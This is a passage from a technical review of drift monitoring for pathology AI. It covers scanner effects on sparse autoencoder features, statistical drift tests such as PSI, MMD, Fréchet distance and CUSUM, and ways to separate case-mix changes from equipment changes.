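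The best result on the unfamiliar sets came from the largest mask that Witte and colleagues tried, so a larger one might do better. Average performance fell from 0.610 with 512 features masked to 0.602 with 1,024, then rose again. With 3,500 of 3,840 features masked, the classifier uses only 9% of the dictionary, and the improvement could come from having fewer features to overfit rather than from removing the scanner's effect. Masking 3,500 random features and predicting relapse from the rest would distinguish these explanations, but Witte and colleagues used random masks only for their robustness index.

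The 340 remaining features would hardly be independent of the scanner if the ranking runs from the most positive weight to the most negative, as the description implies. They would then be the features that most strongly indicate the Aperio, which produced the training images and all four unfamiliar sets.

Witte and colleagues also ranked features by absolute weight, so that masking the top 3,500 leaves those least tied to either scanner. Predicting relapse from only these features gave a validation AUROC of 0.688 on ScanA and 0.687 on ScanB, lower than the 0.714 and 0.704 reached when the Aperio features were kept. The larger masks are therefore doubtful evidence that one can remove scanner information without losing information about the disease.

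### The bounds of the robustness index

Witte and colleagues also measured whether an image's nearest neighbours have the same outcome or come from the same set. Their Domain Robustness Index adapts the original robustness index of de Jong and colleagues. Let ȳ be the average share of neighbours with the same outcome and d̄ the share from the same set. With Y possible outcomes and D sets, the index is

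DoRI = (ȳ − 1/Y) / (1/Y) − (d̄ − 1/D) / (1/D).

The terms 1/Y and 1/D are the shares one would expect by chance. Multiplying out the fractions gives

DoRI = Yȳ − Dd̄.

Witte and colleagues state that the index lies between −1 and 1. With two outcomes and two sets, this is true as long as neither share falls below chance, because Yȳ and Dd̄ then both lie between 1 and 2. But they also calculate the index for all six sets together, where Dd̄ can reach 6 and the index can fall to 1 − 6 = −5. For example, if 55% of neighbours have the same outcome and 50% come from the same set, the index is 2 × 0.55 − 6 × 0.50 = −1.9. Values for two sets and six sets are therefore on different scales.

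The share of neighbours expected to come from the same set by chance is also higher than 1/6 when the sets differ in size. Three of the sets have over 8,000 images and three have fewer than 2,000, so random embeddings would give a share of about 23% instead of 17%. This difference alone would lower the index by almost 0.4.

Neither problem affects comparisons between masks on the same images. In these comparisons, masking by scanner weight consistently raised the index, while masking random features had little effect until 1,024 were masked. So the ranking finds features that separate the sets of images, but removing them hardly improves the prediction of relapse.

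### Two dictionaries from the same data

So far, each comparison has used one trained dictionary. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that retraining can produce different features, citing Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who argue that such features need not form a complete or uniquely correct set.

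Many dictionaries can describe the same embeddings about equally well. One may have a single cribriform feature, active on 6% of tiles, while another has separate features for small and large cribriform glands, active on 4% and 3%. If 1% of tiles activate both, the two features together cover the same 6%. But if hospital A used the first dictionary and hospital B the second, comparing one feature called "cribriform" from each could show 6% at A and 4% at B even if the tissue were the same. A developer who updates the dictionary therefore has to run the new version on the stored baseline images before comparing frequencies.

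Zafeiriou and colleagues tested how much their gland maps depend on the dictionary. They repeated the naming step four times on the same autoencoder and three times on separately trained autoencoders. Across the seven runs, the AUROC of the cribriform map stayed between 0.898 and 0.900, and four other maps were similarly stable. For comedonecrosis, which has the fewest named features, the AUROC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860.

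This result shows that different dictionaries can support equally accurate maps, because the naming step matches each of them to the same outlines. The runs may still have found different individual features, and the features may have differed in frequency. Unnamed features aren't matched to outlines, so we can't judge their stability from this result. All the samples also came from the same collection, and the test did not vary the hospital or scanner independently of the dictionary.

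Changing the encoder is a larger change than retraining the autoencoder, and there is less evidence about its effects. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of sparse features in pathology each examined one model at a time and relied on human review or cell annotations to interpret the features. Features named "cribriform" in UNI2-h and H0-mini could still differ in how much they respond to the scanner.

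### Who has measured prevalence?

None of the four studies below reports how often an individual named feature is active at two hospitals or on two scanners.

| Study | What it measured | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Correlation with cell counts; how many features are rarely active, without a breakdown by site | A feature's frequency at one site |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Activation share, accuracy of maps and grades, total number of active features | Which named features became rarer |
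| Witte and colleagues | How well features separate two scanners, accuracy of relapse prediction | How often each feature is active |
| Tamura and colleagues | Overlap between one feature and outlined tumour | Whether the same feature works at both hospitals |

The closest figure to prevalence is the number of active features per position that Zafeiriou and colleagues give. If feature j has prevalence p_j, the average number of active features is the sum of all the prevalences,

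p_1 + p_2 + … + p_2048.

The features' activation frequencies summed to 46.7 on Leica scans and 48.7 on Hamamatsu scans, so features were active slightly more often overall on the scanner with the poorer grades. But the sum would stay the same if a cribriform feature fell from 5% to 2% while a stain feature rose from 5% to 8%.

Splitting this sum into its 2,048 parts would require no new slides or diagnoses, since the scans from all three machines are public. The licence for UNI2-h restricts the distribution of models derived from it, so the trained models are not public and another team would have to train its own dictionary. Zafeiriou and colleagues could directly count the active positions for each of their 69 named features.

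## How is feature drift detected without new diagnoses?

Counting how often a feature is active requires only images, so a hospital can do it every week without waiting for diagnoses. A drift monitor repeats such measurements and raises an alarm when new images differ from a baseline by more than the hospital's images normally vary. The main difficulty is estimating that normal variation.

### Building a monitor

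The hospital first freezes everything that turns a slide into numbers: the software that finds the tissue, the tile size, the encoder, the sparse autoencoder and each feature's activation threshold. If any of these changes, the hospital must reprocess the baseline slides. Fixed thresholds matter most with a top-k autoencoder, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), because it keeps only the k strongest features, so a feature can drop out merely because others have become stronger.

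The next step is to choose a baseline. Guan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* that a commercial product's training images are rarely available, so they use images from a period when the model works as expected. The baseline should cover several months, to include ordinary changes of reagent and staff, and it should stay fixed. A monitor that compares each month only with the previous one could miss a feature whose prevalence rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, even though this adds up to almost five points in two years.

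The hospital should keep the activations as well as the scores. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitor for chest X-ray software at two British hospital trusts. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers missed that deadline at one trust, so they could report on the images and the software's outputs only for the other.

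The hospital then chooses a window, the set of recent slides to compare with the baseline. A short window reveals an abrupt change sooner but may miss a smaller change that a long window can reveal. A window of a day or two may contain only one or two staining runs, so an unusual batch of dye could look like a lasting shift.

Finally, the hospital needs a drift score and an alarm limit. It can divide the baseline into windows the same size as those it will monitor, score each one against the rest, and set the limit at a value that few of the scores exceed. These windows should contain whole slides and, ideally, whole staining days. Two years of monthly windows give only 24 scores, which is too few to estimate a limit that normal variation would exceed once in a thousand months. Resampling slides gives more scores, but it mixes slides from different days, which hides the variation between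 days.

Guan and Zhou's baseline would understate how much tiles differ between real weeks at a hospital. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 tiles from 33,560 reference tiles and compared each batch with the whole reference set. Each batch is part of the set it is compared with, and it probably includes tiles from most of the same slides, so the scores measure chance variation between tiles.

### One feature on 100,000 tiles

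The simplest drift score tests whether one feature's prevalence has changed. If p_0 is the baseline prevalence and p the prevalence on N new tiles, the usual test statistic is

z = (p − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0) / N).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical amount by which p would vary by chance. Suppose a feature has a baseline prevalence of 20%, and the latest window has 100 slides with 1,000 tiles each. If 22% of those tiles are active, the standard error is 0.126 percentage points and z is about 15.8. If the tiles were independent, a z this large would almost never occur by chance.

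But tiles from one slide share a patient, a staining run and a scan. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation between tiles that comes from differences between slides. With m tiles per slide, clustering multiplies the variance of p by the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A correlation of only 0.05 gives D = 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. Dividing 15.8 by the square root of D gives a z of about 2.2. At this correlation, the 100,000 tiles contain only as much information about prevalence as 1,963 independent tiles.

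Cutting 10,000 tiles from each slide instead of 1,000 would raise z only from 2.21 to 2.23, whereas using four times as many slides would double z. A rare gland form that fills some slides and is absent from others would have a higher correlation between tiles from the same slide. With ρ = 0.2, z is only 1.1.

A hospital can avoid estimating ρ by calculating the prevalence on each slide and treating the 100 slides as 100 measurements. In this example, those values would have a standard deviation of about nine points, so their average would have a standard error of 0.9 points and z would again be 2.2. If some patients contribute several slides, each patient should count as one measurement instead.

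Even a z of 2.2 is optimistic, because the formula treats the baseline prevalence as known exactly. If the baseline also consists of 100 such slides, z falls to about 1.6. Differences between staining days would reduce it further.

A prevalence test also misses a feature that becomes stronger on the tiles where it is already active. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this. For every activation value, it compares the share of old tiles below that value with the share of new tiles below it, and its score is the largest difference. The standard version assumes independent tiles, so it needs the same correction for clustering.

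### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. For a learned feature, one divides the activations into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ_b (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b / p_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of old and new tiles in bin b. Both factors in each term have the same sign, so any difference increases the total. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change.

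With two bins, active and inactive, the rise from 20% to 22% gives a PSI of 0.0024. Prevalence would have to reach about 34% for the PSI to reach 0.1. The rule is even less suitable for rare features. If a feature's prevalence triples from 1% to 3%, the PSI is only 0.02.

The same rule can also produce false alarms, because it ignores sample size. Suppose a hospital sorts slides instead of tiles into ten bins and compares 50 old slides with 50 new ones. Chance alone would then give an average PSI of roughly 0.36. The index is a reasonable measure of the size of a change, but its alarm limit should come from the hospital's own baseline windows. (An empty bin makes the index infinite or undefined, so software usually adds a small constant to each bin.)

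### Two thousand features at once

A single test at the 5% level raises an alarm when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Testing 2,000 features this way would raise about 100 false alarms in every window even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.0025% for each feature and raises the limit to about 4.2. The feature with a z of 2.2 therefore raises no alarm, although it would have if the hospital had treated its tiles as independent.

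That doesn't show that the feature is stable. If the two-point rise is real, the hospital would need about 360 slides for an even chance of detecting it and about 520 for an 80% chance. Testing only the 69 named features in the dictionary by Zafeiriou and colleagues would lower the limit to about 3.4 and the slides needed for an even chance to about 230.

Many features may shift together when a scanner changes, and Bonferroni makes no use of this. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

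p_(i) ≤ i × 0.05 / 2,000.

It then raises an alarm for that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. If 200 features pass, the one with the largest p-value needs a z of only about 2.8. The feature with a z of 2.2 would still raise an alarm only if more than a thousand others had p-values at least as small.

A hospital can also set a joint limit from its own data by recording the largest z among all 2,000 features in each baseline window and choosing a value that this maximum rarely exceeds. This limit accounts for correlations between features, so it may be lower than the Bonferroni limit, but estimating it requires many baseline windows.

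### Comparing whole sets of embeddings

Instead of testing each feature, a monitor can calculate one score from all the embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar images are within each period with how similar they are between periods. If x stands for old embeddings and y for new ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / σ) is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the old set, 0.62 within the new set and 0.55 between them, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. A permutation test then shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a score at least this high. In pathology, the test has to shuffle the labels of whole slides, because shuffling the labels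 of individual tiles would treat tiles from the same slide as independent.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires a similarity for every pair of tiles, or about 20 billion pairs for two sets of 100,000 tiles, so in practice researchers compute it on a sample. It also does not directly show which tissue or feature changed.

The Fréchet distance is faster to calculate, because it reduces each set to its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embedding's entries vary and how they vary together:

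FD = |μ_X − μ_Y|² + Tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_X Σ_Y)^(1/2)).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean rises from 5 to 6 and the standard deviation from 2 to 3, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero even if their shapes differ. The distance is also poorly suited to individual sparse features, which are zero on most tiles and strongly active on a few, so it is better to apply it to the embeddings. (A variant, the Fréchet Domain Distance, is meant to predict loss of accuracy.)

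A third method is to train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. The hospital trains it on half of the slides and tests it on the rest. If it does clearly better than guessing, the images from the two periods differ. The tiles it most confidently classifies as new are a useful starting point for finding the cause. Tiles from one slide must stay in the same half, or the classifier could recognise individual slides and appear to find a shift where there is none.

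*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these approaches on simulated shifts in small images of digits and everyday objects. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the outputs of an existing classifier, with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% |
| MMD on 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% |
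| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% |

Separate tests did surprisingly well despite the correction for multiple testing, but they covered only ten class probabilities. Correcting for 2,000 features would reduce sensitivity much more. The classifier did worst on small samples because it had to learn the difference from half the images, which left only the other half for testing.

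The size of a drift score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. Guan and Zhou compared lymph node tiles from two unfamiliar hospitals, each with its own scanner, with their reference tiles, and divided every score by its baseline value. MMD was about 25 times its baseline at both hospitals. Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by the usual variation in that direction, was about 130 times its baseline at one hospital and 270 times at the other. The classifier's AUROC only doubled, but it rose from about chance level to nearly its maximum.

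### The encoder changes the measured distance

Scores also depend heavily on the encoder. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) calculated Fréchet distances with five pathology encoders and Inception-v3, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They first compared two halves of one collection of breast slides, with 25,000 tiles in each half. This distance, which they call the floor, is what sampling alone produces when there is no shift. They then compared the collection with breast cancer slides from TCGA and divided the resulting distance by the floor. The last column shows the product of the two published figures, which is approximately the distance before normalisation.

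| Encoder | Floor | Distance to TCGA, as a multiple of the floor | Approximate distance to TCGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 98 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 16.3 | 139 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 | 256 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 | 280 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 | 903 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 | 1,332 |

The floors differ about thirtyfold for the same comparison. The difference between the cohorts looks almost 14 times as large with Virchow2 as with Phikon-v2 before normalisation, but less than half as large afterwards. An alarm limit copied from a hospital that uses another encoder would therefore be useless.

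After normalisation, three encoders are at 16 to 17 times the floor and three are at 7 to 8 times. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the lower group understates drift, and recommend using an encoder from the higher group to detect it. This is a reasonable starting point, but the ratios are weaker evidence than they appear.

One reason is that the ratio depends on the number of tiles. Sampling error adds roughly c/N to the distance, where N is the number of tiles in each set and c depends on the encoder. If the two halves of the cohort differ only by chance, the floor is about c/N, and the ratio is

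ratio ≈ 1 + N × FD_true / c,

where FD_true is the distance one would find with unlimited data. Doubling the number of tiles would raise a ratio of 17 to about 33 and a ratio of 7.5 to about 14, with no change in the images. An encoder can thus have a low ratio because its c is large, rather than because it responds weakly to the shift.

The ratio also doesn't account for how much the floor varies. A distance of twice the floor is convincing if repeated comparisons within the baseline all fall within 5% of each other, but not if they range from half the floor to three times the floor. A hospital should therefore calculate the floor many times, using different sets of slides.

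The cohorts differ in more than their scanners. The first collection includes immunohistochemical stains as well as H&E, and Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference from TCGA partly to tissue content and stain choice. When they altered the stain on identical tiles, the two groups remained but were closer together, at 3.3 to 3.7 and 2.3 to 2.6 times the floor. CONCH had the highest ratio in both tests but was among the more stable encoders when Thiringer and colleagues rescanned the same slides, so an encoder that is sensitive to one kind of shift may be less sensitive to another.

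A monitor meant to protect feature-based explanations should start with the encoder the diagnostic model uses, because the named features exist only in that encoder. Another encoder may respond to a change that doesn't affect the model, or miss one that does. A second, more sensitive encoder can still give early warning, provided the hospital doesn't treat its alarms as evidence about the model's features.

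Pooling tiles from all slides can also hide a change. Bhat and colleagues built two cohorts from TCGA with the same overall mixture of two kinds of tissue. In one, each slide contained only one kind, and in the other, each slide contained both in equal parts. The distance between the pooled tiles stayed at the floor of 0.026, while the distance between slide embeddings from the encoder CHIEF was 8.36, about 320 times as large. That ratio is hard to interpret because it compares raw distances from two different feature spaces, which Bhat and colleagues warn against. Pooling still missed the change, which the slide-level prevalence of each feature would reveal.

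### Looking every week

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a hospital repeats the test every week on new slides, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. To keep that chance at 5% across 2,000 features and 52 weeks, a Bonferroni correction would raise the alarm threshold to a z of about 5. The monitor would then miss a small change that lasted all year, because it would test each week separately.

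A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, give the usual form. For increases,

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ_0 − k),

where x_i is the latest reading, μ_0 is the baseline mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum tracks decreases. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. If σ is the standard deviation of the readings in the baseline, common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ.

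Suppose a feature's monthly prevalence has a baseline mean of 20% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Over the next four months, the prevalence is 21%, 22%, 21.5% and 22%. Subtracting 20 and the allowance of 0.5 from each value and adding up the results gives running totals of 0.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.5, so the alarm comes in the fourth month. An ordinary control chart with limits three standard deviations from the mean would not raise an alarm until a month was above 23%.

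Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), simulated a scan archive that received 100 CT images a day. Up to 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-standard-deviation chart raised only one, on day 37. Detection was easy in this case because the researchers had trained the feature extractor on examples of the wrong angle. Features from an autoencoder trained without such examples identified only about 1% of the wrong-angle images.

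The CUSUM reduces the problem of repeated looks but doesn't remove it. With the usual settings and independent, normally distributed readings, it gives a false alarm about once every 168 readings. That is tolerable for one monthly score, but monitoring 2,000 features this way would produce about 12 false alarms a month. False alarms are more frequent when neighbouring readings resemble each other, for example because they come from days that share a batch of dye. Raising the alarm threshold, h, reduces false alarms but delays detection.

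Changes in the mix of specimens can also set off the chart. Luis and colleagues address this with a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which they apply to the findings of the X-ray software. A regression on baseline cases predicts the probability p of a positive finding from the patient's age and sex. To look for a doubling of the odds, the chart then adds

y ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

for each patient, where y is 1 for a positive finding and 0 for a negative one. The same formula could track whether a slide contains a certain feature. If that feature normally appears on 20% of biopsies and 60% of surgical specimens, a positive biopsy adds 0.51 and a positive surgical specimen only 0.22, while negative slides subtract 0.18 and 0.47. A department that began to scan more surgical specimens would not trigger the alarm just because the feature is more common on them.

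Luis and colleagues set each limit by simulating 5,000 runs without drift and choosing a value that about 5% of them crossed. This is sensible when no formula exists, but the 5% applies to each finding and direction separately, so a monitor with dozens of findings would still raise false alarms often.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They call a method statistically valid if it has explicit guarantees about false alarms and missed changes, assumptions stated in advance, and reproducible results. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health products had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

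In their framework, the hospital tests whether the old and new distributions are equal. When a monitor tests many features over time, they recommend controlling the false discovery rate across the continuing series of tests. They prefer testing to three alternatives. Continual learning updates the model as data arrive, but it needs frequent diagnoses and makes it hard to tell which version produced a result. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Monitors based on conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible answers to each case, tend to react only after those sets have grown, and they assume that the order of the cases carries no information.

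The tests they favour also make a strong assumption, that the data within each window are independent. This assumption can fail badly in pathology, as it does for the 100,000 tiles. A test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5% can still raise an alarm nearly every week if it treats tiles as independent. Using slides or patients as the unit fixes most of this problem, although slides from the same staining run remain somewhat alike.

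Testing for exact equality is also unsuitable for a hospital with many slides. Two periods are never exactly the same, so with enough data the test will detect a difference too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues allow for a tolerable loss when they test a model's accuracy, but not when they test for a shift in the data. A monitor could similarly test whether a feature's prevalence has moved by more than, say, two percentage points. The observed rise from 20% to 22% would be at the edge of that tolerance, however many slides the hospital had examined.

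### One score or a panel of features?

Neither a global score nor a panel of individual features is always more sensitive to drift. For example, suppose a monitor has 2,000 independent features and calculates a z-score for each. One possible global score is the sum of the squared z-scores. Without drift, this sum averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 63.

If one feature has a z of 6, the panel raises an alarm because the Bonferroni limit is 4.2, but the global score rises by only about 35, well within its normal variation. If every feature instead shifts by half a standard error, the global score rises by about 500, or almost eight standard deviations, while the panel will probably flag nothing. The global score's advantage would be smaller in practice because real features are correlated, which makes the score vary more.

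A new scanner may well shift many features slightly, while a staining fault might affect only a few. A hospital that runs both kinds of monitor can detect either change, as long as it accounts for both monitors when setting the overall false-alarm rate.

The cause of drift is easier to find with a panel of features than with a single score. A rise in features for blur suggests checking the scanner's focus, whereas a rise in MMD to 0.12 gives a laboratory manager no indication of what to check. For chest X-rays, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) measures drift in image metadata, embeddings and model predictions, which helps narrow down the source of an alarm, though less precisely than a panel would.

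A panel can test only the features in its dictionary. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to cover this gap when comparing sets of everyday photographs. They rank sparse features by how much their activations differ between two sets, then train a classifier on the full embeddings and describe the images it scores as most characteristic of each set. On test sets where only a small share of the images differed, descriptions from the sparse features matched the true difference better than those from a method based on image captions, with an average text similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.30. Because the sets always differed, the test doesn't measure how often the method reports a difference that isn't there.

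Monitoring only named features may miss much of what a pathology model uses. A panel of the 69 named features in the dictionary that Zafeiriou and colleagues trained would be the easiest to interpret, but it would leave much of the model's input unmonitored. Their grading network also relies on unnamed features, and the dictionary fails to reproduce about a quarter of the squared length of the embeddings. Monitoring the dictionary's other features can cover part of what the panel misses. To cover the rest, a global score has to use the original embeddings rather than their reconstructions.

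## What does a drift alarm say about patients, equipment and accuracy?

Before acting on a drift alarm, a laboratory needs to find out whether the patients or the equipment changed, and whether the model has become less accurate, because it can't tell either from the score that set off the alarm.

### One rise, several explanations

Suppose a cohort consists of tumour tiles and benign tiles (here, all tiles without tumour). Let π be the share of tiles that are tumour, a the share of tumour tiles on which a feature is active, and b the share of benign tiles on which it is active. The feature's prevalence is

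p = πa + (1 − π)b.

If the feature is active on 60% of tumour tiles and 5% of benign tiles, and tumour makes up 20% of tiles, then it is active on 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16% of all tiles.

Some months later, the prevalence is 21.5%. The hospital may now receive more cancer cases, so that tumour makes up 30% of tiles (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%). Or the patients may be the same, but a new scanner has raised the feature's rate on benign tiles to about 11.9% (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.119 ≈ 21.5%). A rise in the rate on tumour tiles from 60% to 87.5% would have the same effect, as would many combinations of smaller changes. The prevalence alone therefore can't determine the share of tumour tiles and the feature's rates on tumour and benign tiles.

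As in the earlier cribriform example, the cause of the drift affects how reliably an active tile indicates tumour. The share of active tiles that are tumour rises from 75% to 84% if the hospital receives more cancer cases, but falls to 56% if the feature fires more often on benign tissue.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) defines prevalence shift as a change in how common a disease is, and acquisition shift as a change in how the images are made. It also names manifestation shift, in which the disease itself looks different, perhaps because more patients have had drug treatment before surgery. Manifestation shift could change the rate on tumour tiles even if the equipment stays the same.

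### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what a laboratory would find in the two main cases, assuming its reference slides have the same tissue mix as the baseline.

| Measurement | Tumour grew from 20% to 30% of tiles | New scanner raised the benign rate to 11.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence on all tiles | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Prevalence on benign tiles | 5% | 11.9% |
| Prevalence on tumour tiles | 60% | 60% |
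| Prevalence on reference slides, rescanned | 16% | 21.5% |
| Cancer diagnoses in pathology reports | More | Same as before |
| Scanner records | No change | New scanner |

Stratifying by diagnosis is often the easiest check, because pathologists report on every case anyway. The laboratory can wait a few days for the reports and select the biopsies that contain no cancer. Every tile on these biopsies is benign, so the feature's prevalence on them gives an estimate of b without anyone outlining a tumour. With 1,000 tiles per slide and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, 20 benign biopsies from each period would give a z of about 3.5 for the rise from 5% to 11.9%. The rate on tumour tiles is harder to measure, because slides with cancer usually also contain benign tissue. Using the model's tumour map to separate tumour from benign tissue would be circular, because the new scanner may have changed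 the map too.

Case mix can also change within a stratum. Suppose 10% of benign tiles are inflamed, and the feature is active on 32% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall benign rate is 5%. If the inflamed share grows to 33%, the overall rate rises to 11.9% on the same scanner. Tissue that was missing from the training data can have a similar effect. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019), a network trained on melanoma slides without necrosis (dead tissue) misclassified large parts of necrotic areas as cancer. A hospital using such a network would see more false activations if it started to receive more necrotic samples, even if its scanner stayed the same.

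Rescanning a fixed set of reference slides avoids this problem because the tissue stays the same. If the prevalence measured on them rises from 16% to 21.5%, the cause is the scanner, its software or the ageing of the slides. If it stays at 16%, the scanner is probably not responsible, but the staining still could be, since the reference slides were stained long ago. To test the current stain, the laboratory would have to cut and stain new sections from a control block.

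Records of scanners, software and reagents show when each one changed. If a feature jumps on the day the laboratory opened a new batch of eosin, the new batch is a good lead, though the patients could have changed in the same week. The records are more useful if the laboratory runs two scanners side by side and assigns slides to them at random, because a jump on only one scanner then can't come from the patients. If all biopsies go to one scanner and all surgical specimens to the other, a change in patients could affect only one scanner.

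Guessing the cause of a shift can give a worse estimate of accuracy than ignoring the shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less or because a database fault replaces it with zeros. They simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without knowing who had left. One method, importance weighting, assumes that the customers changed and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. Another, optimal transport, matches current records to past customers and keeps the past outcomes, on the assumption that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

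| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right. When both things changed, which is probably common in hospitals, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

### What other features can add

A single feature can't distinguish more tumour from more false firing, but a panel of features sometimes can. If only the mix changes, and the share of tumour tiles grows by Δ, the prevalence of each feature j changes by

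Δ(a_j − b_j).

The same Δ has to explain the change in every feature. Three invented features show how this works:

| Feature | Rate on tumour tiles | Rate on benign tiles | Prevalence at 20% tumour | Prevalence at 30% tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cribriform glands | 60% | 5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| Benign glands | 10% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Blur | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the cribriform feature rises to 21.5% while the benign-gland feature stays at 34%, more tumour alone can't explain the change. This test requires tumour to be outlined in the baseline slides, but not in the new ones. It also assumes that tumour and benign tissue each look the same as before. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) makes the same assumption when it treats a dataset as a mixture of classes and estimates their new proportions.

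Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) automate a similar test in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. When their monitor detects a shift, it uses the diagnostic model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new images. It then resamples the reference images to match that prevalence and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence changed as well.

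The researchers tested the software on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 images, it correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts. For acquisition shifts in mammography, they instead used 250 examinations of four images each. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of cases in which both prevalence and acquisition had shifted. However, the software counts both a new scanner and a change in the ratio of men to women as changes in the images, and can't tell them apart without patient and equipment records. The researchers did not test it on pathology slides.

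### A correction that depends on the case mix

Some methods go straight from detecting a shift to correcting it. An earlier paper from the same group, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* by Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), proposes correcting the model's predictions after a scanner change. Their software ranks the predictions for images from the new scanner and replaces each one with the value at the same rank in a reference set. If 90% of new predictions are below 0.4 and 90% of reference predictions are below 0.6, a prediction of 0.4 becomes 0.6. The AUROC doesn't change because the cases stay in the same order, but the old decision threshold can work again.

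The researchers tested this correction on mammograms from three unfamiliar scanners, using Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The index rose from 0.295 to 0.651 on one scanner but hardly changed on the other two, at about 0.60 and 0.64. It also hardly changed on lymph node tiles from two unfamiliar hospitals, at about 0.86. The researchers had set the threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity, and for those two scanners and both hospitals, the benefit of the correction was that it largely restored this balance.

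This assumes that the disease is about as common as before. Suppose 20% of the reference slides contain cancer, and a perfect classifier puts exactly those above the threshold. The share of slides with cancer then rises to 30%, with no change in staining or scanner. The uncorrected classifier would still find every cancer, but the correction leaves only the top 20% of slides above the threshold, so the system misses one cancer in three.

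Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider stable prevalence a reasonable assumption in breast screening, where roughly 2% of their images were positive. If the new prevalence is known, the developer can resample the reference set to match it before correcting. They advise against automatic correction if the cause of the shift is unknown. A pathology department has more reason for caution than a screening programme, since a new surgeon or referral contract can change its case mix within weeks.

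### A shift with no single cause

*Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* by Sartori, Rollo and colleagues (2026) shows how hard it can be to find the cause afterwards. Mutational signatures are patterns of mutations that processes such as smoking or faulty DNA repair leave in a tumour's genome. The researchers trained a model on slides from 7,063 TCGA patients to predict how many mutations belong to each of 30 signatures, then applied it to 193 samples from CPTAC, another archive.

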